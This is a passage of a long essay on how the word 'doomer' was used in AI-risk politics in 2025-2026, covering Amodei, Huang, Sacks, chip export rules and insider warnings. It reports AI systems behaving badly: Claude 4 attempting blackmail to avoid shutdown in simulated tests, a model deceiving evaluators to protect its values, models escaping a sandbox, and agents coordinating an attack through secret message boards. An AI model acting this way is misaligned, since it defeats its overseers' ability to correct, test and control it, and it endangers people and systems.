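The most obvious drawback of the name is that it suggests fatalism. Stewart and Shapira spent much of their conversation objecting to an essay in which Dario Amodei had defined doomerism as the belief that doom is inevitable. Shapira makes that definition harder to counter by using the name, since listeners will reasonably assume that he accepts its usual meaning. His show's mission statement refers to "imminent extinction from AGI". Imminent does not mean inevitable, but the phrase is stronger than his own forecast, and it conflicts with the view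 of the doomers who told Lovely that their case never depended on the danger being close. The name might also make it awkward for him to revise his estimate, as the LessWrong author had feared in 2023. He says the estimate is flexible by tens of points, but as the host of Doom Debates he would find a drop to 2 per cent hard to explain.

Calling oneself a doomer can also put off allies. In May 2026 the economist Noah Smith, who had come to think that AI would disempower humanity, told Shapira that his and Yudkowsky's record of getting safety policy adopted was "nil". Smith blamed their habit of addressing officials as if they were on LessWrong, so the word "doomer" was only part of what he objected to.

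Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers in San Francisco, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a podcast recorded on 4 June 2026 that accelerationists had made "doomer" almost a slur for pessimists who would have kept everyone on the farm and blocked the Industrial Revolution. In Silicon Valley, she said, founders gained status by boasting about disruption, for example by promising to automate all human labour. She thought this put impressionable young people off working on safety, and that in Washington the word had been "an extremely effective insult". She based this on many private conversations, not on a count of career choices, and she thought technical safety research was better protected because pioneers such as Hinton had raised the alarm. Shapira used the same contrast in his episode title "DOOMER vs. BUILDER", although he is a software engineer himself.

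A YouTuber known as Asian Dad Energy had said that "scammers and grifters" were packaging AI doom as a product. In *AI Took His Job, But He's Trying to Stay Optimistic* (July 2026), Shapira asked him, "Are you calling me a scammer?" Shapira's show, Doom Debates, does ask for donations, through a registered non-profit. But he has held his views on AI doom since he was about 20, some 16 years before he had a show, which is good evidence that he believes them.

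Most of these disadvantages come from opponents' use of the word and would remain if Shapira stopped using it. This is the best argument for accepting the label, and Stewart came close to making it when he called resistance hopeless. The argument is weaker for people who have never called themselves doomers. Hank Green, a popular science presenter who made a sponsored video with ControlAI, told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", but he appears in an article with "doomer influencers" in its web address.

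## Dario Amodei and the word's use in Washington, 2025

In July 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejected the label in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, the journalist who had put "AI Doomers" in a headline for TheWrap two years earlier. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei said, according to the transcript on The Singju Post, a site that reprints talks and interviews. The Big Technology Podcast released the recording on 30 July.

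Amodei did not complain publicly when The New York Times used "doomerism" in the headline of its 2023 report on Anthropic, but by 2025 the people using the word could harm the company. He had predicted that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. He had also asked the government to restrict exports of advanced chips to China and written against a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. His opponents included Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and David Sacks, the investor who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency.

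### What Amodei denied

Kantrowitz also published a profile of Amodei in Big Technology the day before the podcast. He reported that some people in Silicon Valley saw Amodei as a control-oriented "doomer" who wanted to slow AI down, shape it to his liking and shut out competitors. Amodei spoke first about his father and then answered each charge.

Dario Amodei's father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long illness, when Amodei was in his early twenties. Within about four years a new treatment had raised the cure rate for the disease from 50 per cent to roughly 95. After the death Amodei moved from theoretical physics to biology, and he later took up AI because he thought biology was too complicated for people to work out alone. He told Kantrowitz that whoever found the cure could have saved more lives by finding it sooner, and that he therefore understood "the benefit of this technology",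 which he had described in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He said the people who cheered for acceleration on Twitter had brains "just full of adrenaline" and no moral credibility when they called him a doomer.

The story is good evidence that Amodei wants the benefits of AI. But a person can want them and still think AI might kill everyone. Emmett Shear, for example, called himself a doomer and "basically e/acc" in the same post. The story also supports the accelerationists' main argument, that delaying AI means more people die. Amodei acknowledged the tension between wanting the benefits quickly and warning about the risks.

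Amodei said that he gave his warnings "so that we don't have to slow down". He wanted companies to test each new model more intensively than the last and to invest in safety research, including research on what happens inside the models. Anthropic itself was speeding up. At its developer conference that May, Amodei had said that new models would come out more often, and Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told Kantrowitz that AI coding tools were already making the company's engineers faster. But Amodei said that if models got a few years ahead while the techniques for controlling them stayed the same, he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot". In September 2026 he called for a slower pace.

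Amodei was angriest about the charge that he wanted to control the industry, which Kantrowitz put to him as Huang's view. He called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He said Anthropic was trying to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's precautions. His example was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for when Anthropic will train or release a model, depending on how dangerous it is. After Anthropic published the policy, he said, people at other companies used it to persuade their managers to adopt something similar. This is a strong answer to the claim that he thinks nobody else should build AI, but it doesn't show whether the laws he supports would also suit Anthropic, as more careful critics say they would.

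"People call me a doomer. I'm not, but there are doomers out there," Amodei said. He described them as people who claim to know that nobody can build AI safely, and he called their arguments "gobbledygook". He found it reasonable to think that AI endangers humanity as a whole, but nonsense to think that anyone could prove AI impossible to make safe.

Amodei's definition is narrower than most. It leaves out everyone who only finds extinction plausible, and probably most of those who find it highly probable, because a person can expect failure without claiming to have proved it will happen. Even Yudkowsky thinks people will fail to solve alignment in time, not that it is unsolvable.

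### His own estimates

Amodei gave his two best-known estimates of the risk before and after the Kantrowitz interview. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation was between 10 and 25 per cent, counting both faults in AI and people's misuse of it. In September 2025, less than two months after the interview, he gave Axios a figure of 25 per cent. The later figure is at the top of the earlier range, but the questions were too loosely worded to show that he had become more worried.

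Amodei gave a similar number in the podcast for a different possibility, saying there was "maybe 20 or 25% chance" that AI models would stop improving at some point in the next two years, in which case everyone would make fun of his warnings. Someone who skimmed the transcript could easily mistake this for his p(doom).

In the interview, Amodei placed himself between the doomers and the people "sitting on $20 trillion of capital" who wanted no regulation for ten years. He called both groups "intellectually and morally unserious".

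Amodei's estimate is moderate among people known for worrying about AI, but it is five times the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Shapira, who considers Hinton a doomer at about 20 per cent, would have to call Amodei one too.

"Moderate" describes Amodei's 2025 policies better than "doomer" does. He wanted AI developers to disclose their models' capabilities and risks, but he did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. Percy Liang, who had wanted worried developers to stop, would find that too moderate for someone who sees a one-in-four chance of disaster.

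Amodei rejected the comparison with rolling dice. He described AI development as "a multi-step game", in which a company builds one model, tests it, and decides what to do next. On this view the chance of disaster depends on future decisions, so it can fall if tests reveal problems and companies respond to them.

This works only if the tests reveal a danger before it does harm. People who accept the sleeper-agent argument expect the most dangerous AI to pass its tests because it knows people are watching. Big Technology reported that in simulated tests, Claude 4 repeatedly tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic also found its AI deceiving evaluators when it thought they might rewrite its values. The testers caught this behaviour, which supports Amodei, but the doomers had predicted such deception, and testers cannot know how many cases they missed.

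### Huang and the chip rules

Huang did not at first use the word "doomer" when he criticized Amodei. When a reporter at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris asked him in June 2025 about Amodei's forecast for office jobs, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). He attributed three beliefs to Amodei: that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang thought companies should develop AI in the open, and said, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe."

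Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and had called for a national standard requiring all developers, including Anthropic, to be open about their models' abilities and risks. The company said he stood by his concerns about jobs. Huang did not deny that AI would make some jobs obsolete, but he expected productive companies to hire more people.

By September Nvidia was using the label in its official statements. Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would make American chip companies offer their advanced products to American buyers before selling them abroad. In a statement in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), Nvidia attacked an earlier measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 to limit how many advanced chips other countries could buy. The Trump administration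 had since abandoned the rule. Nvidia called it "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction" and said the government should not revive it.

The new proposal would have cost Nvidia a great deal. It would have required officials to refuse export licences for the most powerful chips, defined as those scoring 4,800 or more. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, by then an older model, scores 16,000.

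The New York Times (2025) reported on 9 September that Nvidia could make as much as $50 billion from selling AI chips to China over the following year. According to the newspaper, the company was lobbying against proposed limits on these sales by portraying the limits as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers". This shocked the Republicans who had proposed them. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who introduced the Senate version, called it an "America First amendment" and did not want American chips to go to the country's enemies. The newspaper also said the label had its roots in effective altruism. That is true of some of the people it refers to, but the word "doomer" was in use on the oil forums before effective altruism existed.

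Huang used the label himself in January 2026, on the podcast No Priors. He said that "very well respected people who have painted a doomer narrative" had done a lot of damage. According to PC Gamer, he conceded that many sensible things were being said, but he thought that when 90 per cent of the message was about the end of the world, it frightened people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Slashdot, relaying a Business Insider report, adds that he thought no company should ask governments for more regulation. It also reports that he called the intentions of those that did "deeply conflicted", though Nvidia has a conflict of interest too when it asks for less.

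He was still making the argument in July 2026, when he said in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) that Washington should not let "science fiction" influence its policy and that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense".

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks was using the label against Anthropic before the interview with Kantrowitz. He co-presents the All-In Podcast, which discussed "doomers" while Congress was considering the ten-year ban on state AI laws. The presenters started with Amodei's forecast about office jobs and accused him of hype. They then criticised effective altruists, former Biden officials and the restrictions on chip exports. Yet fear of extinction did not separate them from the people they called doomers. They agreed several times that AI posed an existential risk, although they sometimes seem to have meant its effect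 on employment.

At about the same time, Sacks told Republicans on X that Barack Obama was taking part in "an influence operation" when he shared claims about job losses from AI. Sacks said that effective altruist billionaires with a history of funding left-wing causes had organised the operation, and that its goal was global governance of AI. He called the network the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". Anthropic had also annoyed the administration by lobbying against the ban on state laws and hiring former Biden officials. The Senate removed the ban from Trump's budget bill on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1.

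In August, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote the post that begins "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints it in full. According to Sacks, doomers had expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He gave three reasons for thinking that this was not happening:

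- The leading models had similar scores on standard tests.
- Companies kept overtaking one another, which should be impossible once one of them has taken off.
- Models were specialising, for example in coding or mathematics, and no single model was coming to know everything.

He called the situation "Goldilocks" because five American companies were competing and none had all the power. He was more afraid that a government and a dominant company would join forces to censor and control people. The post does not name Amodei.

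Sacks's evidence counted against predictions that one company would be far ahead by 2025. It was much weaker evidence against a forecast of take-off in 2027, because people would expect close competition before a take-off. Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He thought the competition protected the public from a single all-powerful AI, while Amodei told Kantrowitz that it made slowing down nearly impossible, because one company's restraint would not stop the others.

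Towards the end of the post Sacks wrote that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself", arguing that AI models still needed people to set their goals, give them context and check their work. The journalist Nick Lichtenberg (2025) was less sure. In *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, he cited a survey showing that layoffs had jumped by 140 per cent in July, with nearly half of them linked to AI and "technological updates". One month's layoffs are weak evidence, particularly when the reasons come from employers.

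In October Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve a company's own interests. Amodei answered with a public statement. In a headline on 21 October, Fortune reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had rallied behind Anthropic and that Amodei had dragged Vice President JD Vance "into the fray". Amodei had brought Vance into the dispute by agreeing with him that the country should pursue AI's benefits while limiting its harms.

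The phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" followed in November. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported Sacks's claim that Americans distrusted AI because rich donors had paid for propaganda. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had defined the term "AI doomer" for Techdirt in 2023. She had since mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced more than $1 billion of their money to a few donors, mainly Dustin Moskovitz's foundation Open Philanthropy. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

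The figures do not show that the money caused the distrust. China and the United States differ in their politics, news media and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people answer. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and job losses, whereas the donors worry about extinction. The Seismic Foundation's finding that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries supports his claim, and it means that if the donors did pay for a propaganda campaign about extinction, the campaign worked badly.

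The billion dollars also paid for efforts to study and reduce the risk, as well as for campaigning. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks of AI and that much of its funding went to science and technology. Weiss-Blatt's research shows that the field depends heavily on a few rich people, and she concluded that it was a "top down" movement. Adelstein replied that the organisations used similar language but did not necessarily coordinate.

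### From a belief to a set of policies

Accelerationists had already stretched "doomer" in 2023 to cover anyone who wanted to delay AI. In 2025 Huang, Sacks and Nvidia applied it to forecasts about jobs, rules about chips and requests for regulation. Fortune (2026), reporting Sacks's warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, defined the "doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be "a net negative for humanity". That definition would include people who expect AI to do more harm than good but don't expect a catastrophe.

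A person can hold one of these opinions without the others. Someone can expect AI to take millions of jobs without thinking it will kill anybody, and Nate Soares fears extinction but not unemployment. Some supporters of chip rules do not mention extinction. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, favoured the GAIN AI Act because chips were scarce and every advanced chip sold abroad was one that American researchers could not use.

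Carson's argument also shows how much the label's meaning had changed since 2023. A law that gave American companies priority in buying scarce chips might well speed up American AI. Nvidia had reasonable objections, including its claim that foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything. But calling such policies "doomer science fiction" turned a disagreement about trade into one about whether the other side's fears were realistic, and let Nvidia associate Republican senators with donors their voters were likely to distrust.

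Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill that December. The word "doomer" may have helped keep it out, but Nvidia also had commercial arguments and Huang had influence with the Trump administration, so nobody can tell how much the word contributed.

### Whether the warnings serve Anthropic

The strongest argument against Amodei is that Anthropic benefits from his warnings even if he believes every word. The warnings advertise its products, as Weiss-Blatt had said of Altman's warnings in 2023. They also came at a useful time, because Anthropic was in talks that summer to raise up to $5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, up from $61 billion.

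Regulation can also protect a large company from smaller ones. Anthropic was earning at a rate of nearly $4.5 billion a year in July 2025. If complying with a law cost every developer $5 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.1 per cent of its revenue, and a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half. Nvidia made a version of this argument in its reply to the interview, accusing Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Open models are a commercial threat to Anthropic, which sells access to its own. In January 2025, just as Anthropic was raising money, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model at a fortieth of its competitors' prices. Limits on chip exports to China would make it harder for DeepSeek to compete.

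The critics also argue that the warnings harm the country. Huang thought they discouraged useful investment, and Sacks thought they could cause America to lose the race with China.

Anthropic's best reply lies in the details of the policies it asked for. A rule that makes developers disclose risks is easier to follow than one that makes them seek permission, and Amodei wanted it to apply to his own company. The law that California passed in September 2025, with Anthropic's support, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which largely answers the argument about start-ups. On China, Anthropic said that export controls would "help secure America's lead" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Critics who say this slows American progress need to explain how keeping chips from a competitor does so.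 Nvidia's explanation is that foreign sales help American companies grow.

The charge of self-interest is stronger on export controls than on disclosure, because the controls hinder Anthropic's rivals. But Nvidia had up to $50 billion in Chinese sales at stake, so a reader who discounts Amodei's opinion for self-interest should also discount Huang's.

Amodei's concern also appears to predate his commercial interest in it. He co-wrote a paper on how AI systems might misbehave while working at Google, before he joined OpenAI in 2016 and years before he had a company to promote. His warnings also put Anthropic at risk by angering officials who could make trouble for it. Amodei told Kantrowitz that many of his peers attacked him every time he spoke up.

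Neither side's finances can settle how dangerous AI is. When Roytburg asked about the billionaires behind the "Doomer Industrial Complex", Adelstein replied that some wealthy people agreeing that the risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

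## The label when laboratory insiders gave the warnings, 2026

In 2025 Dario Amodei angrily rejected the word "doomer", and David Sacks blamed the warnings about AI on a network of rich donors. In 2026 many people who built AI for a living gave the same warnings under their own names. When journalists and officials referred to one of them by name, they often chose a label other than "doomer".

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter. The signatories, who included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off testing environment. Independent investigators later found that the incident was much larger. According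 to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, some 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face through secret message boards.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years working on the early stage of training in which models learn from huge amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and then a few months at Anthropic. Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduced parts of his thread. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

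The thread had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg thought all three made much the same argument and that the public had changed. By September 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building data centres rapidly, so Coxon had an audience that already distrusted the industry. Lichtenberg also suggested an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was right.

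Other insiders supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz described the risk as "scary as hell".

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. He feared that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within a year. Musk and Altman said the same day that they shared his concerns, and Altman told Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's public share offering until at least 2027 for safety reasons.

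### Researcher, whistleblower, doomsayer

Most headline writers described Coxon by his job. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported the morning after that Hubinger thought Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained in Fortune that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. Indulge Express also called him a researcher, as did CBS News in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026) and, in November, an AFP report in The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

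Two other headlines used "whistleblower", on *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026), and on *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, in India's Free Press Journal (Kanchwala, 2026). An eighth headline, The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, used "doomsayer", the older word that The New Yorker had used on its website in 2024.

None of the eight headlines called him a doomer. Fortune came closest, with a headline on Lichtenberg's article that called the episode an "AI doomer moment". The headline on Forlini's article, published the same day, called him a researcher. Eight headlines are too few to judge the press by, but in 2023 The New York Times had used "doomerism" to describe the outlook of the same company's staff.

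"Whistleblower" only partly fits Coxon. A whistleblower usually reveals wrongdoing that an employer has hidden, whereas Coxon mainly reported what his colleagues believed and gave his opinion of the companies' behaviour. The word also suggests someone who makes a sacrifice to speak out, and Coxon did leave two months before his Anthropic stock options would have vested. He kept his OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money" at Stanford University in November. After people on social media mocked him for adding that he liked money, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

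Some writers thought the word "researcher" overstated Coxon's standing. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, put "AI researcher" in quotation marks and noted that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. The British magazine Prospect called him a junior researcher. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had wondered in 2023 whether he himself counted as a doomer. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called talk of the end of the world an absurd fantasy, but said it was equally absurd to describe Coxon as an entry-level employee after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus valued the thread as testimony about what people inside the companies were thinking.

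Marcus's distinction is useful. Coxon had worked among these people and could say what they feared, whatever his rank. But training models did not make him an expert on whether they would kill everyone, which also depends on politics, biology and security. Prospect complained that reporters had hardly asked where the insiders' estimates came from and had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. A job title can therefore mislead readers as "doomer" does, but by encouraging them to trust a forecast because of who made it rather than dismiss it.

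The change is clearest for Hubinger. The 2023 LessWrong post on retiring the word listed him as one of three examples of a doomer under the definition based on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In September 2026 reporters introduced him by his position at Anthropic, although they were quoting him for his views on the danger.

### Hoax, panic and cult

President Trump first responded to the alarm by saying that people would always have something to stop a dangerous AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026). "We'll have a little gear. Boom," he said. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), an NPR report. The next day he wrote on Truth Social that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and warned "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.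 He then told technology executives over a speakerphone that fears of a takeover were a "hoax".

The word "doomer" does not appear in any of these remarks. Axios added it in the headline of Basu (2026), which begins "I am the Hoax Buster" and continues "Trump's war on AI doomers gets personal". Basu observed that Trump had put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Trump was using a vocabulary his supporters already knew, which had never included "doomer".

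Sacks knew the word, and had popularised "Doomer Industrial Complex" the year before. He had given up his post as the president's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in May 2026 but still co-chaired a council of advisers on science and technology. In September he told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and he spoke of a "fear-mongering playbook" (Mint, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*). Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he had suggested someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

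These words imply bad faith, whereas "doomer" had mostly implied foolishness. Since 2023, critics had questioned the motives of people who feared AI, but they could also say that those people did not understand it. That was hard to say of the engineers who had built it, so critics had to explain why a company's own staff and chief executive would frighten its customers. Sacks gave several reasons, including the coming elections and the companies' fear of lawsuits if their products helped someone carry out a cyberattack.

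Sacks's best reply did not rely on labelling his opponents. He told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. Percy Liang had said much the same about Anthropic in 2023, and Amodei had answered that rivals would carry on regardless. Sacks applied similar reasoning to countries when he told CBS that China would race ahead if America paused all development.

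Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, blamed the culture of the laboratories. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, quoted him describing effective altruism on Fox News: "This is really a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult." He said the movement dominated the laboratories and had been predicting the end of humanity since the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing". But researchers had been working on AI since the 1950s, and effective altruism did not exist in the early 2000s. Sankar was presumably thinking of Yudkowsky and his circle, who were warning about AI by then.

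Yann LeCun had compared AI doomism to an apocalyptic religion three years earlier, but he was talking about people outside the big laboratories. Sankar described a cult inside them that was building a "machine god". Townhall restated his view as "AI doomerism is Silicon Valley's science-fiction fantasy", applying the label to the industry that accelerationists had once defended against doomers.

Politicians who wanted regulation used terms that carried authority for the people giving warnings. After Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that "Superintelligence is arriving", Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more "engineers and scientists" would have to speak up. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted her and reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had appealed to "some of the world's leading scientists".

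### Names from the companies' critics

On the left, many writers distrusted both the warnings and the companies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption ignored data centres and AI weapons. Bode thought the real danger was that American regulators no longer worked. Timnit Gebru objected to talk of models "going rogue" because she thought it lets the companies that built them escape blame. The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) recounted her comparison of AI companies to bridge builders, in which people ask who built and inspected a fallen bridge so badly, not why it decided to collapse.

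The Nation, itself a left-wing magazine, attacked this position in "Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers". It mainly criticised the belief that warnings of extinction are marketing, which it called "doomer dismissal". It said nobody had clearly explained how an employee who denounced his company as he left could be advertising for it. It also cited a Pew poll in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026, which suggests that frightening people is poor publicity. The poll is weaker evidence than Coxon's case, because people worry about AI for many reasons and a company might gain investors while losing the public.

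A user in the 2023 LessWrong thread had mentioned the phrase "AI Risk Deniers" but could not find an example. Now it was in a magazine headline. Like "doomer", it fails to specify which risk is meant. Gebru and Emily Bender, two of the people The Nation criticised, reject extinction as a serious prospect but have spent years describing other harms from AI. The magazine also wrote of the "incongruous AI doomerism of the AI elite", so it used the label with some scorn while mocking people for dismissing doomers.

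Prospect thought the difference between boosters and doomers was "less clear than you might suppose", because both proclaim how powerful the technology is. It wanted more attention for dangers that don't depend on superhuman AI, such as the theft of intellectual property and the power of the companies. Gina Helfrich had made a similar objection to "doomers" and "boomers" after the OpenAI crisis. By September 2026 the objection fitted some executives very well, since Amodei and Altman were promoting AI and warning about it in the same week. It applies less well to people such as Coxon, who wanted Anthropic to refuse to let AI systems build their successors, because people can agree that a technology is powerful and still disagree about whether anyone should build it.

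The title of Daniel Roher's film offered a name for people in the middle, "apocaloptimist". In yomoyomo's summary of the film, Roher becomes a complete "AI Doomer" after safety researchers talk to him about extinction. His wife pushes him to meet some optimists, including Beff Jezos, and he cheers up. He then interviews the heads of three laboratories, and Altman tells him that nobody can promise it will go well. The columnist defined an apocaloptimist as someone who admits that the crisis is serious but believes people can still choose a way through it, and concluded that there was no other way to live. Almost everyone reporters have called a doomer would fit that definition, including Yudkowsky when he is less pessimistic. The columnist had to explain the new word but gave only a short Japanese gloss for "AI Doomer".

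### The argument about violence

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". In July, Abrams (2026) made the argument more fully in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, published by Tech Policy Press. Before the attack, the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had told reporters from the podcast The Last Invention that AI would probably end the human race. According to Abrams, Moreno-Gama wrote a manifesto with a list of AI leaders to kill.

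Abrams reasoned that people who think the end is near will accept more risk, and so be readier to support or commit extreme acts to prevent it. The article compared the attack with the bombings of Ted Kaczynski, who wanted to destroy industrial society before it destroyed humanity, and with the Zizians, a group on the fringe of the rationalist community that investigators have linked to six deaths. It also mentioned the Islamic State, which used prophecies of the last days to excuse its brutality. Abrams did not ask anyone to hide the risks, but wanted AI leaders to describe them without "doomerism", here meaning a frightening way of talking.

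The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Abrams cited a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. Hardly any of them have attacked anyone, so the belief alone explains very little about who becomes violent. The examples are also all cases in which violence followed, so the link may be weaker than it looks. And the argument applies only to doomers who think a desperate act might still prevent the catastrophe. Those who have given up on preventing it, as the climate meaning of the word suggests, have no reason to attack a chief executive.

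Abrams's article seems to have drawn no direct reply, but some of what insiders and bloggers wrote that autumn is relevant to it. Coxon said that many executives already softened their words in the press to sound sensible and were more frightened in private. If he was right, the companies were already following much of Abrams's advice. The blogger wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, thought that careful language caused problems too. He cited Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who gave perhaps a 20 per cent chance that within a year AI would stop people living normally, through death, enslavement or related damage such as war. Shlegeris added so many qualifications that wennerberg thought readers would miss the estimate. Hubinger had the opposite problem, reporting a chance of extinction as cheerfully as a piece of trivia.

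Changing the tone does not help much when the claim itself is apocalyptic. Hubinger gave a number without lurid detail, and it still frightened people. If careful wording does not prevent that, the choices are to withhold the estimate or to publish it with the reasons for it, and Abrams's call for transparency rules out withholding it.

### Doom and safety

The psychologist Steven Pinker had expressed doubts about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake, and Pinker declined in an open letter in Quillette. Alexander answered on his blog, quoting Pinker's objections one at a time. To make the first quotation a complete sentence, he added the words "Doomer scenarios have" at the start in square brackets. He evidently regarded "doomer" as a fair name for his own side's forecasts, as he had in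 2023.

Pinker objected that these scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep increasing until a machine knows everything. He thought any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he needed only that trend to continue. He cited a study in which one general factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test. He also compared intelligence to size, saying that people can argue about whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but nobody doubts that a cruise ship is bigger than both. His argument supports the view that AI will surpass people at most tasks, but it does not show that such an AI would want to harm them, a separate step in the case for doom.

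In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* According to the line under its title, the piece would explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". He opened with "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander had helped to write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He acknowledged that 2027 was only its writers' single most likely year and that their median dates were later.

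Pinker's subtitle separates the respectable name "AI safety" from the disputed belief in doom, so that a reader can support one and reject the other. Most people called doomers would object, since they call their own work AI safety. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) said, by contrast, that non-profits that chiefly fear existential risk had "near-monopolized" the term "AI safety". In 2023 a critic on LessWrong had justified saying "doomer" by claiming that "AI safety" now belonged to other people, a justification that no longer holds if Mother Jones is right.

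The magazine quoted warnings more extreme than most from 2023. Paul Christiano, by then a member of OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Yet the headline called him and the others a "freaked out" community. The article added that even within this community, most people expected such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, and did not think them inevitable. Few earlier articles about doomers had included that last point.

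### Whether the word changed

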